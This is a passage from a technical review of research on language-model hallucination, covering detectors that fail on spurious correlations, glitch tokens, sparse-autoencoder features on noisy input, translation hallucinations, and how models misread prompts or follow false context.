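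A high ρ should make these errors hard to detect from perplexity. Suppose there are 200 cities, each a single token. When ρ is 0, a model that has learned the statistics gives each city a 0.5% chance for an unknown person, so the perplexity is 200, compared with about 1 for a memorised person. When ρ is 0.9, the city that goes with the surname gets about 90%, so the perplexity is about 1.1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even this small gap would be enough to separate the two groups if every memorised person had a perplexity of exactly 1. In a real model, perplexities vary from person to person, and the two groups probably overlap.

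The results are consistent with this. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most of them were no longer usable. Linear probes got worse too. Wang and colleagues plot these scores as curves and do not print the values. In a variant where the wording of a question, rather than the surname, is correlated with an attribute, perplexity had an AUROC of about 1.0 without the correlation and collapsed as the correlation grew. With surnames, the models also gave unknown people the matching attribute more often as ρ rose, which confirms that they were using the correlation.

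The test changes only a middle name, so it might partly measure how easily a model overlooks one short word, as in knowledge overshadowing. A second experiment makes this less likely. The team continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on web text mixed with the invented biographies. This time the unknown people had randomly generated names, and detection still failed at high ρ.

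### Training a model to refuse

Refusal fine-tuning might teach a model to avoid errors that a detector cannot spot. It adds examples in which the correct response to a question about an unfamiliar person is "I don't know". Wang and colleagues made such examples 12% of the fine-tuning data, then tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people whose names came from the same distribution.

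As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people. They also answered fewer questions about known people correctly, almost entirely because of refusals rather than wrong answers. The training had evidently not taught them to distinguish known people from unknown ones. A model that had learned to refuse questions about some attributes was also no more likely to refuse questions about the rest.

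The correlation affected models with 1 billion parameters as it did models with 100 million. Even the largest of these is tiny by current standards, but Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar pattern in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but about as many of the repeated ones or slightly more. They did not establish what caused the repeated errors, so spurious correlations may account for only some of them.

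### Why a learner that generalises is confident

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. The training examples are points on a sphere, each labelled +1 or −1. In one part of the sphere, the patterned region, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time. This region represents people whose surnames predict their birthplaces. In the rest, the random region, each label is equally likely, and a learner can get it right only by memorising each point. The learner outputs a number, whose distance from zero is its confidence. A detector flags every output whose confidence is below a threshold.

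The learner in the argument is kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new point from the labels of training points, with nearby points usually counting most. Its behaviour depends on how far the influence of each training point extends and how closely it has to fit the labels:

- If each point influences only its immediate surroundings, the learner memorises the training set and outputs zero everywhere else. Detection is then trivial, but the learner has no idea what to predict for a new point.
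- If it smooths over the labels, it learns the pattern but loses the memorised facts in the random region.
- If it fits every training point exactly and still predicts well on new ones, it can both memorise and generalise. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, and it is the closest of the three to a language model, which needs individual facts as well as regularities.

The main theorem covers benign overfitting. With enough data, the learner's confidence on unseen points in the patterned region approaches 0.98 (99% minus 1%), so a filter with any threshold below that will accept those answers. A learner that generalises has to use the correlation, which makes it confident about every unseen case that fits the correlation.

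This confidence is mostly justified, since 99% of the unseen points in the patterned region have the predicted label. The theorem therefore shows that confidence can't distinguish a remembered fact from a good guess, or identify the 1% of exceptions. In the surname experiment, a guess based on the surname at ρ = 0.9 would also usually be right, about nine times in ten for a new member of the population. It counts as a hallucination only because the person in the question doesn't exist.

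The theorem also leaves a small gap in confidence between memorised points, at exactly 1, and unseen ones, at about 0.98. A threshold of 0.99 would separate them in the idealised model but is unlikely to in a real one. The argument extends to transformers only through an approximation for extremely wide networks, whose training behaves like kernel regression. It also covers only output confidence, so it does not rule out a probe that finds a useful signal in the internal vectors.

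### Real models and a stand-in for ρ

Researchers can't set ρ in a commercial model's training data, so to test real models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and estimated the strength of association from Wikipedia. They had each model answer every question ten times and took the most common answer. They divided the number of articles that mention both the question's entities and the answer's by the number that mention either, and sorted the questions into five groups by this ratio.

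Self-rated confidence and self-consistency both rose with this overlap. The team tested only these two measures on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, because they ran those models through online interfaces that do not expose a model's internals. They also ran the other detectors on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Detection performance fell as overlap rose, and most detectors did barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

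One question asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020. The answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model gave the Association for Computing Machinery. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer is 0.0785, about eight times its overlap with the right answer (0.0099).

Overlap is an imperfect stand-in for spurious correlation because things also appear together when they really are related. Overlap with the model's answer will often be high because the answer is correct, and a good model should be more confident in such cases. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that an answer's frequency in the training text was a strong sign of truth in one type of question answering, though such counts were weak predictors by themselves. The rise in confidence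 is therefore poor evidence of spurious correlation. The fall in detection is better evidence, because AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones and does not depend on how many there are of each. But the fall could still reflect something else that tends to accompany overlap, such as how famous the people and places are.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, avoided the problem by intervening in the model. They blocked attention to the subject of a question and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If a wrong answer depended on the subject more than correct answers do on average, they called it an associated error. One example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", because Obama has real ties to Chicago and the two names often occur together. But when a model names a city for an obscure person, the person's name usually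 has little influence on the answer.

These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3-8B:

| Signal | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal vector at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Internal vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Some of the difference follows from the selection, which chose errors that depend on the subject, as correct answers do, so the attention result is unsurprising. But the selection did not use the answer's probability, and the score based on it still dropped to chance. Refusal training showed the same contrast. After training on other errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that type, but after training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of the associated type.

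*QuCo-RAG* (2025) looks up documents before answering when the names in a question are rare in the training text. Cheang and colleagues' data help explain why rare subjects can look like the main danger, since errors are more common for obscure subjects. But associated errors made up about 1% of all errors for the least popular subjects and 29% for the most popular, so a system that looked up documents only for rare names would miss the associated errors about popular subjects.

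### Can better detectors find them?

Repeating the question is the least promising way to expose these errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of one Llama model's hallucinations were identical across ten runs. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected. That result was almost inevitable because they had selected errors that didn't vary. Answer probability did little better, but small neural networks that took the model's internal vectors as input scored 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same data set.

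*PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of detectors, also found that output probabilities did poorly on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Their AUROC was 0.54. Most of the internal methods it tested were near chance as well. Two trained probes averaged about 0.88 on another benchmark, but the better one on TruthfulQA scored 0.73. Internal signals thus contain some information that the output lacks, but not enough to reliably detect errors that follow popular associations.

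Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, show how an overall score can hide this weakness. They tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors and counted openly uncertain answers separately from confident mistakes. The seven methods that use uncertainty gave their highest hallucination scores to the uncertain answers, which a reader could have spotted anyway. Some errors persisted through every rewording of the question, even when the model was allowed to say "I don't know". The detectors missed half of these on average, though results varied widely. Methods that read the model's internal states did better on these persistent errors than methods that rely on its written output.

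A second model can help detect errors. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to another model and trained a probe on that model's internal vectors as well. For Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors on science questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. It works because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong. The advantage may be smaller for spurious correlations, since models that learn from the same web text could pick up the same ones. To save money, *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) proposes consulting the second model only when self-consistency is intermediate, but this would leave errors that a model repeats every time unchecked.

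In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead disturbed the prompt to see how the answer changed. One of their prompts describes a musician who was associated with Warner Bros. Records but *not* with the act All-Stars, and asks the model to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the correct answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. The record label fits both men and is presumably more strongly linked to Clapton.

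Their detector neutralises each keyword in turn and measures how far the model's preference between the two candidates shifts. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the test on the others. If the model was wrong, removing the misleading keyword often makes the model rely on the clue it had neglected, so neutralising that clue now shifts its preference strongly. If the model was right, the removed keyword was usually the decisive clue, and the remaining keywords favour neither candidate. A classifier learns to tell these patterns apart.

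This method had an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists where separate tests had shown that Llama-3.1-8B knew the relevant facts. Semantic entropy scored 0.518, and the best detector that reads internal states scored 0.730. Without further training, the classifier scored 0.931 on musicians, athletes and buildings. So an error can be detectable even when the model's output looks confident, at least when the prompt contains a clue that the model could have used. Tong and colleagues' method would probably do much worse on Wang and colleagues' test, where there is no such clue because the unknown people have no birthplace to recover.

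This method did worse on the full set of scientist questions, which includes facts the model did not know (0.794), and on mathematical word problems (0.747). It also needs a second candidate answer and many runs of the model. On the full set, a method that compared both candidates with the scientists' written profiles scored 0.987. Checking an answer about the world this way requires someone to find such a text first, whereas a response that contradicts its prompt can be checked against the prompt itself.

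## What does a model represent when the input is garbled or contains tokens it barely saw in training?

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before they train the model, usually with a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts from single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. The model then trains on a different and usually much larger collection of text. If a string was common in the sample but is rare in the larger collection, its token is in the vocabulary but rarely appears in training.

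Byte-pair encoding can produce tokens that rarely appear in training, even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text, because it keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while building longer ones. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitromeFan", apparently a username, and also "TheNitrome", an intermediate token. The tokenizer encodes the full username as the longer token, so "TheNitrome" appears in the model's input only if someone writes it without "Fan". The blog post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* lists a count of 8 for "Nitrome" and 0 for "TheNitrome".

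### An embedding that training hardly touched

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about "TheNitrome", and it described curry. When they put a space after "The", the model correctly described Nitrome, a game studio. The space changes the tokens. Li and colleagues report that the studio's name then becomes "Nit" and "rome", though the blog post lists "Nitrome" as a single token. Either way, the model no longer receives "TheNitrome".

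The fault lies in the first step of encoding, where the model looks up each token's embedding. Training adjusts an embedding when its token occurs in the input. If the token is absent, the only change comes from weight decay, a common technique that shrinks parameters a little at every step:

e ← (1 − ηλ)e

Here e is the embedding, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.00001 (an invented value), the embedding of a token that never occurs shrinks to 0.7% of its original length over 500,000 steps. Without weight decay, it keeps its random starting value. Neither vector contains information about what the string means. The rest of the prompt is intact, which may be why the reply about curry is phrased as an answer to the question but is on the wrong topic.

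In models that use one matrix for both the embeddings and the readout, the vector of a token that never appears in training still changes, because every training step lowers that token's probability. These updates push the vectors of all unused tokens in a similar direction.

### Finding under-trained tokens

According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), Rumbelow and Watkins first documented these "glitch tokens" systematically in 2023. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, then automated the search. They ranked tokens by the length of their embeddings or, in models that use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, by how close their vectors were in direction to those of known unused tokens. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2%, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%.

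Land and Bartolo checked their embedding-based ranking of tokens on OLMo, whose training text is public. The embeddings correlated with how often each token occurred in that text. When they tested almost the whole vocabulary, about 90% of the tokens that failed were in the top 2% of the ranking. Across the models they studied, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

The number of under-trained tokens depends heavily on how closely the tokenizer's training text matches the model's. Pythia 6.7B and OLMo 7B use essentially the same tokenizer, built from the collection that Pythia was trained on, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 14 under-trained tokens in Pythia and 178 in OLMo. In the code model StarCoder2, they traced several such tokens to single documents, including a list of solutions to a word game. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of StarCoder2's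 under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them, and attributed this to overfitting to large code repositories.

These errors may come with visible uncertainty, unlike errors caused by a strong association. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for glitch tokens by searching for inputs that maximise the entropy of the model's predictions. It reports finding more of them than earlier methods did in tests on ten models.

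Newer models still have the problem. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. It classed a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary met this definition. Most of these tokens are probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense. A model receives a token as a single vector, so it can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

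A model described the token "fortawesome" as a fort-building game. When the prompt had "fort awesome" instead, it described an icon library, the relevant answer. The wrong description still involved forts, so the embedding for "fortawesome" seems to have been better trained than the one for "TheNitrome".

Tang and colleagues tried to repair such tokens by replacing each one with shorter tokens that spell the same string, leaving the text and the model's weights unchanged. Searching for the best split for each token fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average. Undoing only the last merge fixed about 40% in the three models where they tried it. Deleting the merge from the tokenizer did harm, because the tokenizer also uses it to build other words. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8 but also a step towards "Infrastructure".

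Shorter tokens reveal more of a string's letters, so they should help with spelling and counting even if the original embedding was good. A second test is more informative because it covered questions about named things, exact copying and code completion. It used 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models, and replacing them with shorter tokens raised accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. The text and weights stayed the same, so at least this part of the error came from how the models represented the original tokens.

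Tang and colleagues also cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, but that report describes a different fault, in which Claude Opus 5 invents the rest of an unfinished prompt made of ordinary words.

### Pure noise

An under-trained token leaves the rest of the prompt readable. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied inputs with little or no structure left, using sparse autoencoders to express each internal vector as a combination of features.

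Their first experiment used CLIP ViT-B/32, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. It processes patches of a picture much as a language model processes tokens. The team fed it 1.3 million images of random pixels and trained a separate autoencoder on the vectors from each of its 12 layers. To find out what each feature represented, they ran 50,000 photographs through the model and looked at the 16 that activated the feature most. In the early layers, features responded to simple patterns such as mesh or grass. One feature at layer 9 responded to bookshelves, and one at layer 12 responded to elephants.

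Some features, when added to the vectors of 32 unrelated photographs, changed the model's label for all 32 to the label that went with the feature, so those features affect what the model computes.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model imposes meaning on noise, but much of that meaning may have come from the photographs. CLIP arranges pictures by content, so even a random direction might have similar pictures at its far end. The team did not report the same test for random directions or an untrained network. They trained a second set of autoencoders from different starting points, and the two sets shared 35% of their features in the first three layers but only 14% at layers 5 and 6. They interpret this drop as a sign that the middle layers explore many possible concepts, but it could also mean that the noise contained few stable features for an autoencoder to find.

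### Shuffled words

For text, the team used the 12-layer model Pythia-160m and autoencoders trained on ordinary web text. They shuffled the text in blocks of 30, 10, 6 or 2 words, or word by word, and counted the active features. These are the averages for four of the layers:

| Layer | Normal text | 30-word blocks | 10-word blocks | 6-word blocks | 2-word blocks | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
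| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 80.2 | 91.5 | 130.4 | 149.0 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 14.9 |

The largest absolute increase was at layer 9, where shuffling single words activated 81 more features. Suresh and colleagues take this as evidence that the middle layers activate more concepts when the input is disordered. But the proportional increase was larger at layer 11, the second-last layer, where the count rose from 31.6 to 85.7. The effect therefore isn't confined to the middle of the network.

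The higher number of active features on shuffled text may also reflect how the autoencoders were trained, rather than more meaning in the language model. They learned to reconstruct vectors from ordered text. Shuffled text produces unfamiliar vectors, and an autoencoder may need many features to approximate an unfamiliar vector, whatever it represents. Training a second autoencoder on shuffled text would help to test this explanation. If the count stayed high, the extra features would more likely belong to the language model.

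The corresponding result for images is weaker. When the team shuffled small patches of photographs, the number of features the autoencoder used at layer 6 rose from 966 to 1,004, or about 4%. The model's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so it is hard to regard each of these features as a separate concept. The count was somewhat related to errors. A classifier using only this count predicted whether CLIP would mislabel a photograph with an AUROC of 0.65, or 0.61 when the patches were shuffled.

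### Predicting unfaithful summaries

The third experiment tests directly for prompt divergence. Gemma 2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, summarised 1,006 articles, and a separate model, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). Gemma always chose the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

For each article, the team recorded the highest activation of each of 16,384 features while Gemma read it. A regression then compressed these values into four weighted combinations and used them to predict the summary's score. The team fitted the regression on nine tenths of the articles, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every article.

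The best predictions came from layer 11, with an R² of 0.271. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(h − ĥ)² / Σ(h − h̄)²

where h is the actual score, ĥ the predicted score and h̄ the average. A value of 0.271 leaves almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, and the typical error is only about 15% smaller than if one always guessed the average. When the task was just to tell whether a score was above or below the median, the predictions were right 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At layer 18, the last layer they tested, the features predicted the scores no better than chance.

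These predictions use only the prompt, so some information about the coming error is present before the model starts writing. That information may only reflect the article's length or unusual subject, which would presumably make it harder to summarise. A comparison with predictions based on length and topic alone would show how much the internal features add. The articles were intact, so the experiment does not test whether garbled input leads to hallucination. It does link errors to particular features, whereas the shuffling experiment only counted features.

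The appendix's results on other benchmarks also raise doubts about the special role of the middle layers. On TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, features from layers 1 and 11 both had an AUROC of 0.61, even though layer 1 is so early that it can do little more than register the words. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the prompt, features from layer 11 scored only 0.54, while a method that compares the wording of several answers scored 0.66.

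### Removing ten features

To test whether the features cause errors, Suresh and colleagues picked the ten at layer 11 that mattered most to the regression. They set these to zero and left the rest of each vector unchanged while Gemma processed each article. Among the 252 articles with the worst summaries, the mean hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

For one of these articles, about a review of care for older people in Wales, Gemma's first summary gave a completion date that the article does not mention, and the new summary left it out. Another summary got a high score mainly because it was vague. It described a boy's story as a lesson in staying positive and omitted his illness, which the new summary included. The score therefore also penalises summaries that leave out the main facts.

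The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the team chose these articles for their extreme scores. A group chosen this way tends to score closer to the average when measured again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Simply rerunning Gemma would not show the effect, since it would produce the same summaries. But any small change to its internal vectors can produce a different summary, and a summary that already scores 0.91 has little room to get worse. If a change has no tendency to help or harm, and the scores are as spread out afterwards as before, the group's expected new score is

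m + r(0.91 − m)

where m is the mean for all articles and r is the correlation between the scores before and after the change. If m were 0.5 (an invented value), a correlation of 0.54 would be enough to produce the whole fall to 0.72.

The team did not report a control in which they removed ten random features from the same articles. That control would show how much of the improvement comes from disturbing the model in any way. They also gave no results for the other three quarters of the articles, where the same change might have made good summaries worse.

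## How can a model misread a clear prompt?

Models also misread prompts that use only common words and would be clear to a human reader. The earliest systematic evidence comes from machine translation, where a misreading is easy to spot because the output should match the source.

### Translations unrelated to their source

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) showed that translation systems could produce text with no connection to the source sentence. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of the work, the team took German sentences that a system translated well into English, inserted one extra token and translated them again. They counted a hallucination when the two translations had almost no words in common. They could produce hallucinations in 73% of the sentences when the system always chose the most likely token, and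 in 48% when it used beam search, which keeps several candidate translations at once. The figure for a very small transformer was about 15%.

These rates come from a deliberate search for failures. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) points out that such errors are rare in clean text, so researchers have often had to provoke them.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the fragile sentences were the ones a model had memorised. They measured memorisation as

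mem(i) = E[M | i in the training set] − E[M | i left out]

where M scores how closely the model's translation of sentence i matches the reference translation, and E is the average over models. They trained ten models on different subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs to estimate it. They then put each of 30 common tokens in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones. At least one token caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only one of the random ones. The gap depends on the choice of M: when only exact matches with the reference counted, it shrank to 8 against 4. The memorised sentences were also odd (one was just "mjam" repeated, translated as "gobble"), so their oddness may have contributed.

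The team also added wrong sentence pairs to the training data. In one version, they paired each of 21 German sentences with a thousand unrelated English ones, and the model translated 16 of the 21 into repetitive loops. In another, they paired each of 21 English sentences with a thousand unrelated German ones. When the resulting model was given 21 German sentences it had never seen, it translated 8 of them by copying an English sentence from its training data. It turned a sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation into one about a football player's victory.

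These experiments show that false pairings in the training data can cause output that ignores the source, but not which part of the model fails. Agarwal and colleagues reported signs of problems in both the attention weights and the stability of the decoder, but Raunak and colleagues described attempts to fix the problem by stabilising the decoder as inconclusive. They guessed that the first kind of noise disturbs the decoder and the second disturbs the encoder, but they didn't test this.

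### Attending to the wrong part, or to nothing

Ji and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites *Sticking to the Facts* by Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) for two claims, that encoders learn wrong correlations and that decoders attend to the wrong part of the source. Tian and colleagues measured neither. Their introduction asserts that models learn wrong correlations but doesn't attribute this to the encoder. On attention, they conjecture that a model writes content words *without* attending to the source.

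They worked with WikiBio. One fact box gives Frank Lino's dates and mentions an FBI surveillance photo, and a standard model called him a "criminal defense attorney". He was in fact a member of a crime family. "Defense attorney" is a fluent continuation of "criminal", which a model can produce without consulting the box. To catch such words, Tian and colleagues gave each one a confidence score:

C = A + (1 − A)P

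A runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the model relies on the source. P is the word's probability under a separate language model that favours template words such as "born" and "is". A low C therefore means that the word carries information but does not come from the source.

When a model was trained to keep C high, human raters judged 86.8% of its sentences faithful, up from 79.6%. This supports the conjecture only moderately, because the sentences also became shorter (17.0 words instead of 19.1), which left less room for errors. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) provides more direct evidence. It estimated how much each source token contributed to a translation and found that the model largely ignored the source during hallucinations. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) nevertheless repeats the survey's version.

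### Reading a word too soon

A model can also attend to the right word but retrieve the wrong meaning. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) give the example of a prompt in which John goes fishing and walks over to the bank, and the model has to answer whether he can make an ATM transaction. A model that answers yes has mistaken the riverbank for a financial institution.

The embedding of "bank" is the same for both senses. Over several layers, attention copies information from "fishing" into the vector at "bank", which gradually comes to represent a riverbank. But the tokens of the question pass through the same layers, so at layer 10 attention can copy to them only what the first nine layers have written at "bank". If that is still closer to the financial sense, the question's tokens receive the wrong meaning. The vector at "bank" may be correct by layer 25, but only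 later layers can use it, and by then the model may have already computed an answer.

Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, where two processes run in parallel and the result is wrong if they finish in the wrong order. Other work supports the premise that meaning builds up gradually. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers favour frequent tokens as a statistical guess, which later layers revise to fit the context. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), predictions read from early layers resembled those of a model that is given only the preceding word.

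Lepori and colleagues tested the idea mainly on gemma-2-9b-it, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a clue, a subject and a yes/no question, with zero to five unrelated Wikipedia sentences as distractors. The team asked two questions about each subject, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and counted the pair as correct only if the model got both right. Random guessing would score 25% on average, and always answering yes would score zero.

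Without distractors the model was close to perfect, and its accuracy fell as the team added them. To study the errors, they chose the setting in each data set with accuracy closest to 50%:

| Data set | Example of a clue | Question pair | Distractors | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | The speaker is holding a fishing rod | Is the bank a geographical feature? A financial institution? | 3 | 50% |
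| Facts | Egypt's capital is no longer called Cairo but Beirut | Is the capital named Beirut? Cairo? | 1 | 49% |
| Gender | The soldier is somebody's grandmother | Is the soldier a woman? A man? | 1 | 85% |

A single irrelevant sentence made the model fail half of the pairs about capitals. The gender questions were much easier, with a lowest score of 85% in any setting.

### A window that closes halfway

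The race account requires a point after which further improvement at the token "bank" comes too late. Three measurements put this point near layer 20, about halfway through the network. In one, the question tokens attended most to the subject in the middle layers. In another, the logit lens, applied at the last token, showed no difference between questions the model would get right and those it would get wrong until about layer 20.

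In the third measurement, the team blocked attention to chosen tokens in five layers at a time. Hiding the distractors raised accuracy and hiding the clue lowered it, but both effects disappeared in the second half of the network. In a smaller Gemma model with 26 layers, they disappeared around layer 10, so the cutoff seems to scale with depth. Hiding the clue hides it from every other token, including those in the question, so the test shows when the model uses the clue but not whether the information reaches the question through "bank" or directly.

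To follow the subject's meaning, the team copied its vector from successive layers into a prompt that asks the model to describe a placeholder word. For "bow" in a context about ribbons, the model described a weapon at layers 0 and 6 and a decorative knot at layer 8. For "spring" as a source of water, it described a piece of Java software at layer 0, the season at layer 6 and the water source at layer 8. Distractors delayed the correct sense, as the race account predicts. But for some questions the model got wrong, the correct sense never appeared at any layer, so timing alone can't explain those errors.

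### Moving the meaning earlier

If a correct meaning arrives too late, moving it to an earlier layer should repair the answer. The team tried this in three ways:

- In cross-patching, they took the subject's vector from a run without distractors and put it at the same layer of a run with them.
- In backpatching, they took the vector from a later layer of the distracted run and put it at an earlier layer of the same run.
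- In frozen backpatching, they also held that vector constant through all the layers in between, so that it received no extra processing.

All three raised accuracy on every data set, while adding random noise to the vectors helped only slightly. Ordinary and frozen backpatching did about equally well, which suggests that accuracy improves because the meaning arrives earlier, not because the model does more computation. These results are the best evidence for the race account, because the repair uses only information that the distracted run itself computed.

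The size of the gain is less informative, because the team tried many combinations of layers for each question pair and counted a success if any of them gave two correct answers. This search improved accuracy on the ambiguous words by more than 30 percentage points, but no single pair of layers achieved that gain. Patching into the earliest layers often made answers worse. A user also could not apply the repair in practice without knowing which word to patch and which layers to use.

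### Delay or dilution?

A simpler explanation is that distractors dilute attention. Attention weights sum to one, so every additional token takes a share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clue is one token whose score is 3 higher than that of each other token. With n other tokens, its weight is

e³ / (e³ + n)

or about 50% when n is 20 and 14% when n is 120. The clue then contributes less than a third as much to the vector at "bank".

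Dilution explains why distractors hurt and why hiding them helps. It could also cause the delay, since "bank" would need more layers to acquire its meaning if the clue contributed less at each one. The two accounts differ over backpatching, because if dilution kept the clue from reaching "bank", no later layer would contain the correct meaning to move. But a later vector may also represent the riverbank more strongly, so backpatching could still help if the question's attention to "bank" were diluted too. Lepori and colleagues did not test the accounts against each other.

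Results from other models are evidence against the simplest dilution account. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026, *Memory vs. Context?*) gave 31 open models prompts that state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. They placed a passage about plant cells between the statement and the question. If irrelevant text only diluted attention, the passage should have made the models follow the prompt less often. But with a 128-token passage, Pythia-2.8B followed the prompt 93% of the time, up from 29%. When the same passage came before the false statement, the prompt was just as long, but the rate was only about 41%. The race account doesn't predict this either.

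The effect was inconsistent in newer model families. The same passage lowered the rate by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and 39 points in Ministral-3 models, though a few models in both families followed the prompt more. Content matters as well as length. True statements about other countries' capitals made nearly all the Pythia models follow the prompt less. This is consistent with dilution if text that resembles the clue gets higher attention scores and so takes a larger share of the attention.

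On this evidence, the race account explains some errors in short prompts, and dilution probably contributes to the delay, but neither is a general theory of distraction. Both studies used short prompts by current standards. Lepori and colleagues' longest had 100 to 200 tokens, and Fouilhé and colleagues added at most 1,024. Earlier work had found that models use information in the middle of much longer prompts least well. Lepori and colleagues saw the same pattern with five distractors on the ambiguous words, and more reliably in Llama-2. With 512 tokens of other capitals, Pythia-1.4B followed the false statement 29.6% of the time when the statement came first and 7.8% when it was in the middle.

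### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

A renamed capital is harder for a model to read correctly than an ambiguous word because the model has a competing answer stored in its parameters. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training. How often they do so varies widely between experiments. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, contrasts an older study in which models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time with another in which they followed the contradicting text about 96% of the time. The older study swapped names inside existing passages, so the rest of each passage conflicted with the new name, while the other used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

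Recent commercial models nearly always follow a short false statement in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, each preceded by one false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer and the user then said that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. The models switched less often on well-known facts. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the false answer for 84.6% of the obscure facts but 53.8% of the popular ones.

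Keeping the original answer is not clearly an error here, because a user who mentions a disagreement has not said which source is right. Another of Jeripity Venkata's conditions tests prompt divergence better. In it, the user told the model to use its own knowledge and then supplied the false sentence. Depending on the model, 6% to 71% of answers still followed that sentence. So a model can also diverge from its instructions by giving too much weight to other text in the prompt.

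These high rates of agreement are consistent with the errors that models made on the altered riddles, because the riddles require more than copying. A false sentence about a film's director contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it. The riddle about keys doesn't contain the word "locksmith", so the model has to combine the clues to reach that answer while a familiar one competes with it.

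Small differences in wording can change whether a model copies an answer given in the prompt. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B never preferred the true capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Perhaps "of course" is associated with well-known truths, while the question-and-answer format encourages copying. Stating the false capital twice instead of once made every Pythia model follow it in at least 85% of cases. Changing "is London" to "is not London" made little difference to the smallest Pythia model but lowered the largest one's preference for London by 42 points. The smallest model seems to have responded to the presence of the name, much as Olmo-7B did to "Lion King".

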